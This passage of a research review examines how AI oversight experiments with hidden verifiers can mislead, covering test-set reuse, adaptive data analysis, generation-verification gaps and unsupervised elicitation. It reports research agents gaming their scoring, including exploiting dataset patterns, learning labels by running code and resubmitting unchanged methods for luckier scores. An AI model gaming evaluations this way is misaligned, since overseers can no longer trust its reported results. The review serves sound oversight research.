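Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the behaviour only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they planned their submissions more carefully and did the same things. Each dataset also had a second test set, meant to differ from the training data, but methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code datasets also did well on this second set. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents develop methods on several datasets and that researchers test the results on entirely new ones.

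Even without cheating, 0.97 would not be an ordinary test result because, as the researchers acknowledge, unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing among methods. The transfer results are better evidence, and they suggest that the best method works on more than the chat task, though its PGR on code was only half as high. These transfer results might be a little too high if the researchers used correct labels to adjust the settings.

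### Human researchers see scores too

A person who changes a method after seeing its score does the same thing as the agents, but more slowly. Burns and colleagues also checked ground truth many times during development, but they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. The large gain from their confidence loss is more credible because the student was GPT-4, and they had not tuned the method to that model.

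Using ground truth for a single decision, such as when to stop training, can change the result a good deal. Stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end raised PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and by about 5 on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues point out that some of this gain is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

AI agents in machine-learning contests usually choose their final entry by its score on validation data, which they have already used many times to guide their search. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), earlier experiments found that choosing by the hidden test score instead would add 9 to 13 percentage points to the share of contests in which they win a medal.

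### The best of a hundred equal methods

The size of this luck is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a researcher tries 100 variants of a method on a test with 1,000 items. All of them have a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. Each measured score then varies around 70% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145,$$

or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So the best variant will appear to score about 73.6%, which is 3.6 points too high.

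If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, every variant has a true PGR of 0.5, but the highest-scoring one will seem to have a PGR of 0.68. The researcher could publish this as an improvement of 0.18 without seeing any labels or doing anything dishonest.

The error grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 2.2 points for 10 variants to 4.7 points for 1,000. A test with four times as many items halves the error. The error is also smaller when variants make the same mistakes, as real variants of a method tend to do. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the error falls by half, from 3.6 points to 1.8.

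In the Anthropic study, luck of this kind probably explains only a small part of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. But the calculation assumes that the researcher chose all the variants before seeing any scores, whereas the agents chose each new method in response to the earlier ones.

### When each score shapes the next attempt

Statisticians call this situation adaptive data analysis. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use an artificial example to show how much worse it can get. They generated 20,000 items with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every item a random label. They used half for training and half as a holdout set, which is meant to give an unbiased final score. Because the labels are random, no method can have a true accuracy above 50%.

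An imaginary analyst looks for attributes that seem to predict the label, and keeps one only if it is related to the label in the same direction in both halves of the data. The 500 most promising attributes then vote on the label of each item. This vote is right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, but half of the time on new data.

The standard deviation of a score on 10,000 items is 0.5 points, so this result is about 26 standard deviations too high. Picking the best of a million independent guessers would have given a score only about 2.4 points too high. The analyst's score was further off because the analyst checked every attribute against the holdout set. Each attribute that passed had a tiny accidental advantage there, and the vote added up 500 of these advantages. A researcher who tries many small changes to a method and combines those that raised the score could make the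 same mistake.

#### How many test items are enough?

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how the number of test items must grow with the number of scores, $m$, to keep all the scores within a fixed margin of the truth. The table leaves out constants and shows how much the required number of test items increases when $m$ goes from 100 to 10,000.

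| How the researcher chooses and scores the variants | Items needed grow with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All variants chosen in advance, exact scores | $\log m$ | 2 times |
| Each variant chosen after seeing earlier scores, exact scores | $m$ | 100 times |
| Each variant chosen after seeing earlier scores, noise added to each score | $\sqrt{m}\,(\log m)^{3/2}$ | 28 times |

The middle row is no better than the standard solution of collecting new test data for every score. Adding noise helps because it hides the influence of any single item, which makes it harder to fit a method to chance features of one test set.

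These bounds are worst cases and apply only to data from a single source. If the items all come from one collection of chat preferences, the bounds show how well a score predicts performance on further items from that collection, but not on maths or code.

### Releasing less information

Adding noise to the answers reveals less about the test set, and so does answering only some of the questions. The 2015 paper proposes a method, Thresholdout, in which the analyst also measures each result on training data. If the training and holdout results are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. In the example with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. But it would be awkward to use in a weak-to-strong experiment, because the designers have only the supervisor's labels for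 the training data, and the answers of a student that improves on its supervisor won't always match those labels.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, have a method that does not need a training score. They designed it for contests in which participants submit entries again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder gives a new score only if the entry clearly beats the participant's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so that participants can't learn from small random differences. After $k$ submissions on $n$ test items, its error is at most of order

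$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however the participants choose their entries. With an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that by 10, but it multiplies the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

These guarantees are too weak to be useful for a test with 1,000 items. Ignoring constants, the Ladder's bound for 100 submissions is about 17 percentage points, nearly all of a 20-point gap, and even the lower limit is about 7 points.

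#### One bit at a time

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and tell the researcher only whether a submission improved on the previous best. Suppose someone may make $T$ submissions and has just had the $j$-th improvement. The first submission always counts as one. The other $j-1$ improvements can fall in only so many places, so the number of possible feedback histories is

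$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

The researcher's choices can depend on the test labels only through this history, so the test score is within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the true one, except with a small probability $\delta_j$ that the experimenter sets in advance. With 50 submissions, 5,000 items and a total failure probability of 5% spread over seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 1,000 items, the margin at the seventh would be about 10.5 points. To get it down to 1 point would take roughly 110,000 items.

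Bertran and colleagues also tested this feedback on research agents that ran on Claude, using eight datasets ranging from census data to language modelling. The agents found models at least as good as they did with full numerical scores. So withholding the numbers may do little harm, at least on tasks like these, where the agents already know which standard techniques to try.

Ordinary repeated scoring led to little overfitting in the experiments. Agents overfit more when they had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on data they had never seen.

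A second test can pick out such cases. Another model describes the method in 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent tries to reproduce the result using only that description and the training data. If the method depends on accidents of the validation set, the description is too short to pass them on. The test caught all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. A similar test could work for weak-to-strong methods. The fresh agent would get the description and the supervisor's labels but no access to the scoring service.

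#### Budgets and prices

A cap on submissions is the simplest budget, but the experience of Wen and colleagues shows that it limits only how many scores the agents get, not how much they learn from each one. An exact PGR gives them far more information than a yes or no. Wen and colleagues did not try combining the cap with yes-or-no feedback, which would probably have helped more than the cap alone. Even that combination would not have stopped the agents from learning about labels by executing code.

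*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proposes charging for each score and spending the money on new test data. The total charge for $M$ questions grows with $\log M$ for a user who ignores earlier answers, and with $\sqrt{M}$ for one who might be adapting to them. This scheme would suit experiments with a hidden verifier better than most research, because new test items can be generated at almost no cost.

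### One score on new data

The simplest and most reliable defence is to choose the final method first, then score it on data that played no part in the choice. In the example with 100 equal variants, the winner would score 70% on average on a new test, and the apparent PGR gain of 0.18 would disappear.

Some work with AI agents already follows this rule. The instructions in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tell the agent that the test data is not in its workspace and that only the operator will run the final evaluation, after the agent's 12 hours end.

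In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up to the weak-to-strong study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception or flattery in small models, and see their scores on three to five benchmarks per fault. The researchers then choose among the leading methods with a benchmark the agents don't know about, and test the chosen method in simulated conversations without using those results to select anything. They warn that the best of roughly 150 scored methods looks better than it is. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions.

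The final test needs enough items to keep sampling error small. A single score on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way at 95% confidence. On a 20-point gap, that is 0.14 in PGR, even if the supervisor's score and the ceiling are exact. With 4,000 items, the PGR margin falls to 0.07.

The source of the new items also matters. More items from the same dataset help detect a lucky score, but a method that exploits some peculiarity of the dataset will do just as well on them. Detecting that kind of method requires a dataset from another source, preferably with another kind of task. When Wen and colleagues moved from chat to code, the PGR of their best method fell by half. The new dataset can serve as this check only once, because researchers who revise the method after a poor result have started to tune it to that dataset too, and they need another one for the next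 final score.

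## Does hiding the verifier remove the advantage of checking over producing?

Hiding the verifier can make an experiment misleading even if no information from the verifier leaks, because the supervisor's job changes. People hope to oversee very capable AI systems because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Without the verifier, the experiment may test oversight without that advantage.

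### How much does a judge add?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. A model $f$ produces several answers to each problem, and a judge $g$ scores them. The scores $\hat u_g$ determine the weight $w$ that each answer gets. If the judge only accepts or rejects, accepted answers have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. The gap is

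$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average quality of the unfiltered answers and the other term is the average quality after filtering.

Suppose a student is right 60% of the time, and a supervisor accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the supervisor accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 73% are right, a gap of 13 percentage points over the student's 60%. The automatic verifier would accept only the 60 right answers, for a gap of 40 points. Hiding the verifier shrinks the gap by about two thirds in this example but does not remove it.

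More generally, let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $\beta$ its blind-spot rate. The gap is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-\beta)}{pt+(1-p)\beta}$$

This is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge can therefore help even if it could not have solved the problems itself.

The calculation pools the accepted answers from all problems, as does verifier gain, the measure used in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). Song and colleagues filter the answers to each problem separately and then average, which can give a different result. Suppose the student is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 30% of the time on the other half. The same supervisor raises these figures to 94% and 44%, an average of 69%, so the gap is 9 points instead of the 13 from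 pooling. If the student never solves a problem, even a perfect verifier has no correct answer to select.

A student's gap, the improvement it gets from having its answers judged, depends on the judge. An automatic verifier that makes no mistakes gives the largest possible gap. The supervisor's unaided gap is the improvement that remains when the supervisor has only the problem and the answer. The student can also judge its own answers, and if the gap from doing so is large, it could improve without any supervisor.

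### The case against hiding the verifier

The worry about these experiments rests on three premises:

1. Many methods of oversight work only if checking an answer is easier than producing it.
2. In code and mathematics, the automatic verifier supplies much of that ease.
3. Hiding the verifier takes that ease away.

If all three are true, the experiment tests oversight without its main resource and makes it look less useful than it is.

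#### Which methods need easy checking?

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains the reasoning behind assisted oversight. People miss many of the bugs in a large code base, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. Debate and critique both rely on this, since the supervisor only has to recognize a flaw rather than find it.

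Critique can make answers worse when the critic cannot check them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers using a judge's criticism. The answers had to satisfy a list of constraints, and a program counted how many they satisfied. The model's first answers satisfied 84% of the constraints. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, the figure fell to 70%, whereas telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. Giving the model a complete and correct list of the failures raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the figure nearly as much as one that saw neither.

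Weak-to-strong training depends less on checking. The student improves on its supervisor's labels because of how it generalizes from them, and the supervisor never has to recognize a good answer from the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), which is about choosing among several weak supervisors, explains that a student learns the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one worked example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. The labels still have to contain some information about the right answers, but hiding the verifier removes little that this method uses.

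*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method that falls between critique and weak-to-strong training. A weak model comments on a strong model's answers without giving a correct answer or a verdict. The strong model then learns to answer without the comments as it would have answered with them. The weak model's comments have to be useful to a model that knows more, even if it can't judge answers reliably.

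So the first premise is true of debate and of most critique, but much less so of the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

#### How much of the ease comes from the verifier?

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier. Its verdicts must track the truth, checking an answer must take far less work than producing one, and a model trained against the verifier must not be able to learn to get wrong answers past it. Such verifiers exist today only in formal domains, where the checker is a proof kernel, a running program or the rules of a game. In a simulation of choosing the best of many answers, a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved half the improvement of a perfect judge.

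But mathematics is also easy to check for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using judges that saw only the problem and the answer. Judging improved the results more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of general or specialist knowledge, where the judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

The gap can be large even without the matcher, as in Rajput and colleagues' results on hard competition problems. Of the roughly 108 answers that gpt-4.1 accepted, about 104 were right. Filtering raised accuracy from 61% to 96%, a gap of 35 points. The gap with the matcher was 39 points, so hiding it narrowed the gap by only 4 points for this judge.

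gpt-4o-mini, a weaker judge, lost much more. It accepted so many wrong answers that its gap would be at most 18 points even if it accepted every right one. The matcher made checking much easier for gpt-4o-mini but barely easier for gpt-4.1, which could probably solve most of the problems itself.

#### What is left without the verifier?

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers harder mathematics, using 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the material is open-ended, such as proofs, so an answer matcher could not score it. Instead, mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or followed from an earlier mistake.

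Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that guessed at random would be right about 50% of the time on a problem where the model got 20% of its steps right. A judge that approved every step would exactly match the model's success rate, so a judge must catch some errors to beat that rate, but the comparison doesn't show how much filtering would help.

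Across all three models, 58% of the steps were right. As a rough estimate from the published scores, keeping only the steps that GPT-5 accepted would raise that share to between 86% and 95%. The range is wide because the summary scores fit two different pairs of acceptance rates. Using Llama-3.3-70B to filter the same set of steps would raise the share to only about 60%, because it approved nearly everything.

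In general, the judges that missed the most errors were also the worst at solving such problems. This fits Zhou's finding that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it first commits to an answer of its own. That method amounts to checking by solving, so it won't help a supervisor who can't solve the problem.

Song and colleagues varied the judge and the student separately. The gap was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable student. When a smaller model judged a larger one, there was sometimes no gap.

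Even very simple checking rules don't guarantee that checking will be easier than producing. Wei gives Sudoku as a prime example of a task that is hard to solve and trivial to check, but on four-by-four puzzles, Song and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two abilities only for the largest models they tested. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2-72B from 9% to 26% but did nothing for the smaller Qwen2 models. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better, but a weak supervisor facing a harder task could also lack a substantial advantage in checking.

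The student also usually gains little from checking its own answers. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge of another model family. A judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembled the judge's own solutions. Some models also had little to gain because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

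A student can sometimes improve its results without judging any answers. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, had models produce many answers and chose the one whose final part the model had written with the least uncertainty. This worked about as well as a majority vote on mathematics, science and coding problems. On an engineering design task, where a majority vote isn't practical, it improved results by 20% over a single attempt. Supervision experiments should therefore test whether the supervisor beats this kind of selection.

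#### Does the conclusion follow?

A capable judge keeps most of the advantage of checking over producing when the verifier is hidden, but a weak judge keeps little of it. Many of these experiments deliberately use weak supervisors, so the third premise is largely true of them.

The conclusion still doesn't follow for every experiment. If an experiment represents a task that has no verifier, hiding the verifier makes the experiment more realistic. The objection is much stronger when the experiment represents ordinary software work, where reviewers can run tests.

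### Could mathematics be too easy to oversee?

The opposite worry is that checking is still too much easier than producing, even without the verifier. A supervisor can check whether a step in a written proof follows from the previous ones without understanding the strategy of the whole proof. Apart from standard results, everything needed for the check is on the page. One false step is enough to reject the proof as written.

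Many tasks that people want to delegate can't be checked just by reading the work carefully. Whether a research plan is good, for example, depends on how experiments would turn out. An oversight method that works on proofs because the supervisor can go through them line by line may fail on such a plan.

Kumar and colleagues give a small example of an error that can't be found by reading the answer alone, however carefully. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

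The effect was large on a collection of claims that annotators had checked against source documents. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims they flagged and the share of sound claims they left alone. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least 10 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

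In an experiment with a hidden verifier, the supervisor usually has all the relevant material and lacks only the verifier's verdict. An overseer of real work may lack some of the material too. Suppose such an overseer still accepts 90% of right answers but also accepts 80% of wrong ones. If the student is right 60% of the time, 63% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 3 points over the student's own accuracy instead of 13. A method that needs a gap of 10 points would therefore pass the test on mathematics but fail when used with this overseer.

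Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasons checking can be easier than producing. Some problems take less computation to check than to solve. For facts, recognizing the right answer may be easier than recalling it. And people can recognize great writing that they could never produce. Mathematics and code mostly test the first reason, so results from them are weak evidence of whether a supervisor can recognize a true fact or a good essay.

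The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking facts than producing them. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than 1 point between the two on trivia questions, even for models that answered only 14% to 41% of the questions correctly. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognize a fact before they could produce it.

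These results are compatible because the tests were different. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models could reject false answers supplied by someone else, whereas Song and colleagues tested whether a model could reject its own wrong answers, which had already been plausible enough for it to produce. Filtering a student's answers resembles Song and colleagues' test when the supervisor and the student share misconceptions.

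Models can also be worse at checking than at producing. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and continued training, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that most research shows an advantage for checking, but cites a study in which language models were better at writing the expected result of a software test than at recognizing which expected results were correct.

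Both worries can be true of the same experiment. The supervisor's advantage in checking over producing may be much smaller than a software reviewer's but still much larger than that of someone who has to judge a research plan.

### Christiano and Wentworth on whether checking is easier

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks checking is usually easier than producing. He expects people to delegate much of AI safety research to AI systems and check the results. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, explains why he disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a June 2024 post.

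Wentworth's evidence comes from things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He believes that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects delegated safety research to go wrong in the same way, since people won't know what to look for.

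These examples show that checking can be hard, but Christiano's claim is that it is easier than producing. Someone who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator could hardly have built a better one. Christiano points out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answers that reviewing seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error.

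In an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased set of examples. People think of guessing a password or solving an equation, which are problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop.

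Christiano replies that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the overseer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This doesn't help when a program looks obviously fine but hides a trick, so Christiano relies on a second AI system to find the trick, since people can usually confirm a flaw once they are shown it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often a non-expert fails to recognize a real flaw after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth suspects that this is common and cites the unreliability of juries. He adds that we would rarely notice such cases, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggests studying cases where the truth can be checked. For example, if two people disagree about whether a program has a security hole, one of them can try to attack the program.

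That is an experiment with a hidden verifier, in which the supervisor judges the alleged flaw from the argument alone and the attack shows who was right. In the closest existing results, from Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped the judge in some pairings of models but not in others, so they don't clearly favour either side.

Experiments can't test Wentworth's hardest cases, such as judging whether a biology paper's result is correct from the paper alone, or whether a refrigerator is the best choice for a buyer's long-term values, which the buyer may not fully understand. But experiments show that whether checking keeps its advantage depends on the judge as well as the task. GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B graded the same proofs, and only GPT-5 did much better than a judge that approved everything. Christiano's claim has the least support when a weak supervisor checks a strong student.

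### Varying the gap on purpose

Researchers can't measure how much easier checking is than producing on a task without ground truth, so they can't design an experiment with the same gap as the real task. They can instead test the same method on tasks with different gaps and see how much the method depends on easy checking.

For code, the easiest way is to give the supervisor part of the test suite. Suppose the student writes a correct program 60% of the time, correct programs pass every test, and the supervisor accepts any program that passes the tests it has.

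| Wrong programs that pass the supervisor's tests | Accepted programs that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0 points |
| 50% | 75% | 15 points |
| 25% | 86% | 26 points |
| 10% | 94% | 34 points |
| 0% | 100% | 40 points |

If debate helps at 26 points but not at 15, we shouldn't expect it to help with research plans. If weak-to-strong training works equally well at every level, that would confirm it doesn't depend on checking. The final score has to include tests the supervisor never had, because otherwise a student could learn to get credit for faulty programs that pass the supervisor's tests.

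Another way is to limit the time for checking, as Bowman and colleagues did in their reading test. For a model, the experimenter can instead limit how much it reasons before giving a verdict. In Pandit and colleagues' study, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 out of 100 at marking proof steps on its lowest reasoning setting and 75 on its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments barely helped a smaller version of the model. The experimenter should therefore vary how much the model reasons for each judgment rather than how many judgments it makes.

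A third option is to vary the supervisor's tools. The supervisor might be allowed only to read a program at first, then to run it on a few inputs, and finally to run it without limit. In mathematics, the supervisor might be allowed to check individual steps in Lean but not the whole proof.

The experimenter should measure the gap at each level of access, because accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to access. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source text, it still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Withholding half of a document could therefore leave the gap almost unchanged. Extra material can even make a judge worse. On news summaries, access to the original article improved the judge's precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A smaller share of the judge's complaints were about real errors,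 presumably because a good summary can differ from the reference.

The problems and the student should stay the same throughout, since both affect the gap. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sets a good example by varying problem difficulty, the answering model's strength and the judge's strength in separate controlled experiments. Training changes the student, so one measurement at the start isn't enough. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

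## Do the results hold for tasks that have no verifier?

Someone judging a maths solution without the answer key is in a similar position to someone judging a research plan, since neither can look up the right verdict. But the maths problem still has a right answer, which a program can check in a second. A method that works on such problems may fail on tasks where the truth is vague, disputed or slow to appear.

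### What hiding a verdict leaves unchanged

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI on. The table applies them to a maths problem with a hidden answer key and to judging a research plan.

| Property | Maths problem | Research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Experts may disagree |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | The research may take years |
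| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Each plan needs its own experiments |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly | A good plan can fail through bad luck |
| Solutions can be ranked by quality | Only by averaging right-or-wrong verdicts | Only if reviewers agree on a scale |

Hiding the answer key takes these advantages away from the supervisor but doesn't change the problem. The dataset's builders will have left out questions without a single right answer. The student was also trained on a great deal of text by people who agree about what makes an answer to the remaining questions right.

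*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into crisp ones, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment on it is also systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Because they shared this belief, a panel of them would have marked the right answer wrong.

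An experiment with a hidden verifier can reproduce the flawed judgment, but not the missing criteria. Supervisors in these experiments also usually judge one answer at a time. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about a task that requires combining many judgments: estimating from a body of research whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing such a system. If they are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand cases. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is wrong, they all miss it about once in ten cases. A supervisor could judge every study correctly but, by treating them as independent, be far too confident that the system has no secret goals.

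The correct answer may also come too late to be useful. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that advises on the design of an experiment, where feedback comes only after someone has run it. Sometimes finding out the answer is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that even for a vague question, like whether a research idea is good, the answer eventually shows up in benchmark scores, whereas nobody can safely deploy a misaligned superintelligence to see what it does.

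### Making benchmarks less tidy

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added some of these difficulties to tasks with known answers. They tested methods that need no labels for the task itself. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to draw out what a model represents as true, using only unlabelled examples. Easy-to-hard generalization used labels only from an easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another.

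The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which had only been pretrained, and they had to judge statements true or false without written reasoning. Some methods changed the prompt. In bootstrapped prompting, for example, the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt, and labels the examples again, over several rounds.

Other methods used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), compares the activations for a statement followed by "True" with those for the same statement followed by "False". The probe turns them into two probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes

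$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is zero. Neither term depends on whether the statement is correct, so a probe that detects some other yes-or-no property of the statement can score as well as one that detects truth.

#### A feature more conspicuous than truth

On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the model had to choose which of two solutions was correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a line in which a professor endorsed the answer of one solution, chosen at random. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. This is probably because the professor's opinion was more salient to the model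 than exclamation marks were.

Two other datasets already contained a competing feature. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes, each probe based on a direction in which the activations varied strongly. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness.

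#### Mostly safe examples

Someone who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless code to learn from. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with Ctrl-Z, a dataset of command sequences that an AI agent ran on a computer. They made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5.

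With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger Llama scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87, and the imbalance didn't affect it because it never used those examples. On the smaller Llama, the probe scored 0.67. The researchers' blog version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that the unsupervised methods already did poorly with balanced examples, partly because they picked up on features such as length.

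Imbalanced training data did not always hurt CCS. On GSM8K, CCS got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but did at least as well as before when every solution was wrong. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it.

#### Questions without an answer

For the last test, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low truth scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. With $G$ for the maths scores, $P$ for the scores on opinions, and $\mu$ for their averages, the measure of relative confidence was

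$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

This measure is 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 0.8 when their averages are equal but the maths scores have four times the variance. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 0.6, including some that separated right from wrong maths solutions quite well. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics.

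#### How far the warning goes

No method did reliably well on all three challenges. Ensembles of probes helped on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and combining unsupervised training with easy-to-hard training helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn that testing on GSM8K or standard preference datasets alone would probably make methods look better than they are. In real use without ground truth, a method's failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

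These results may even overstate how well the methods work. An unsupervised probe doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers picked the end that gave the better score, which requires ground truth. They also chose which layer of the model to read based on how well CCS did on ordinary GSM8K. On the other hand, the models are old and could not reason before answering, and the mixture of maths and politics is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge.

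They did not test weak-to-strong training, but a similar problem could arise there. Suppose reviewers label 400 research plans as good or bad, and 240 labels match the plans' real quality while 280 match how confident the writing sounds. A student that learns whichever property best fits the labels would learn confidence. Correctness in maths and code probably stands out enough to avoid this, but the quality of a research plan may not.

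### Is failure more informative than success?

The usual defence of hidden verifiers is that they provide a model system that can isolate one mechanism. Elasky and colleagues, for example, present their debate experiments as a test of a "narrower prerequisite" for debate, namely that a critic helps the judge at least where a program can verify the answer.

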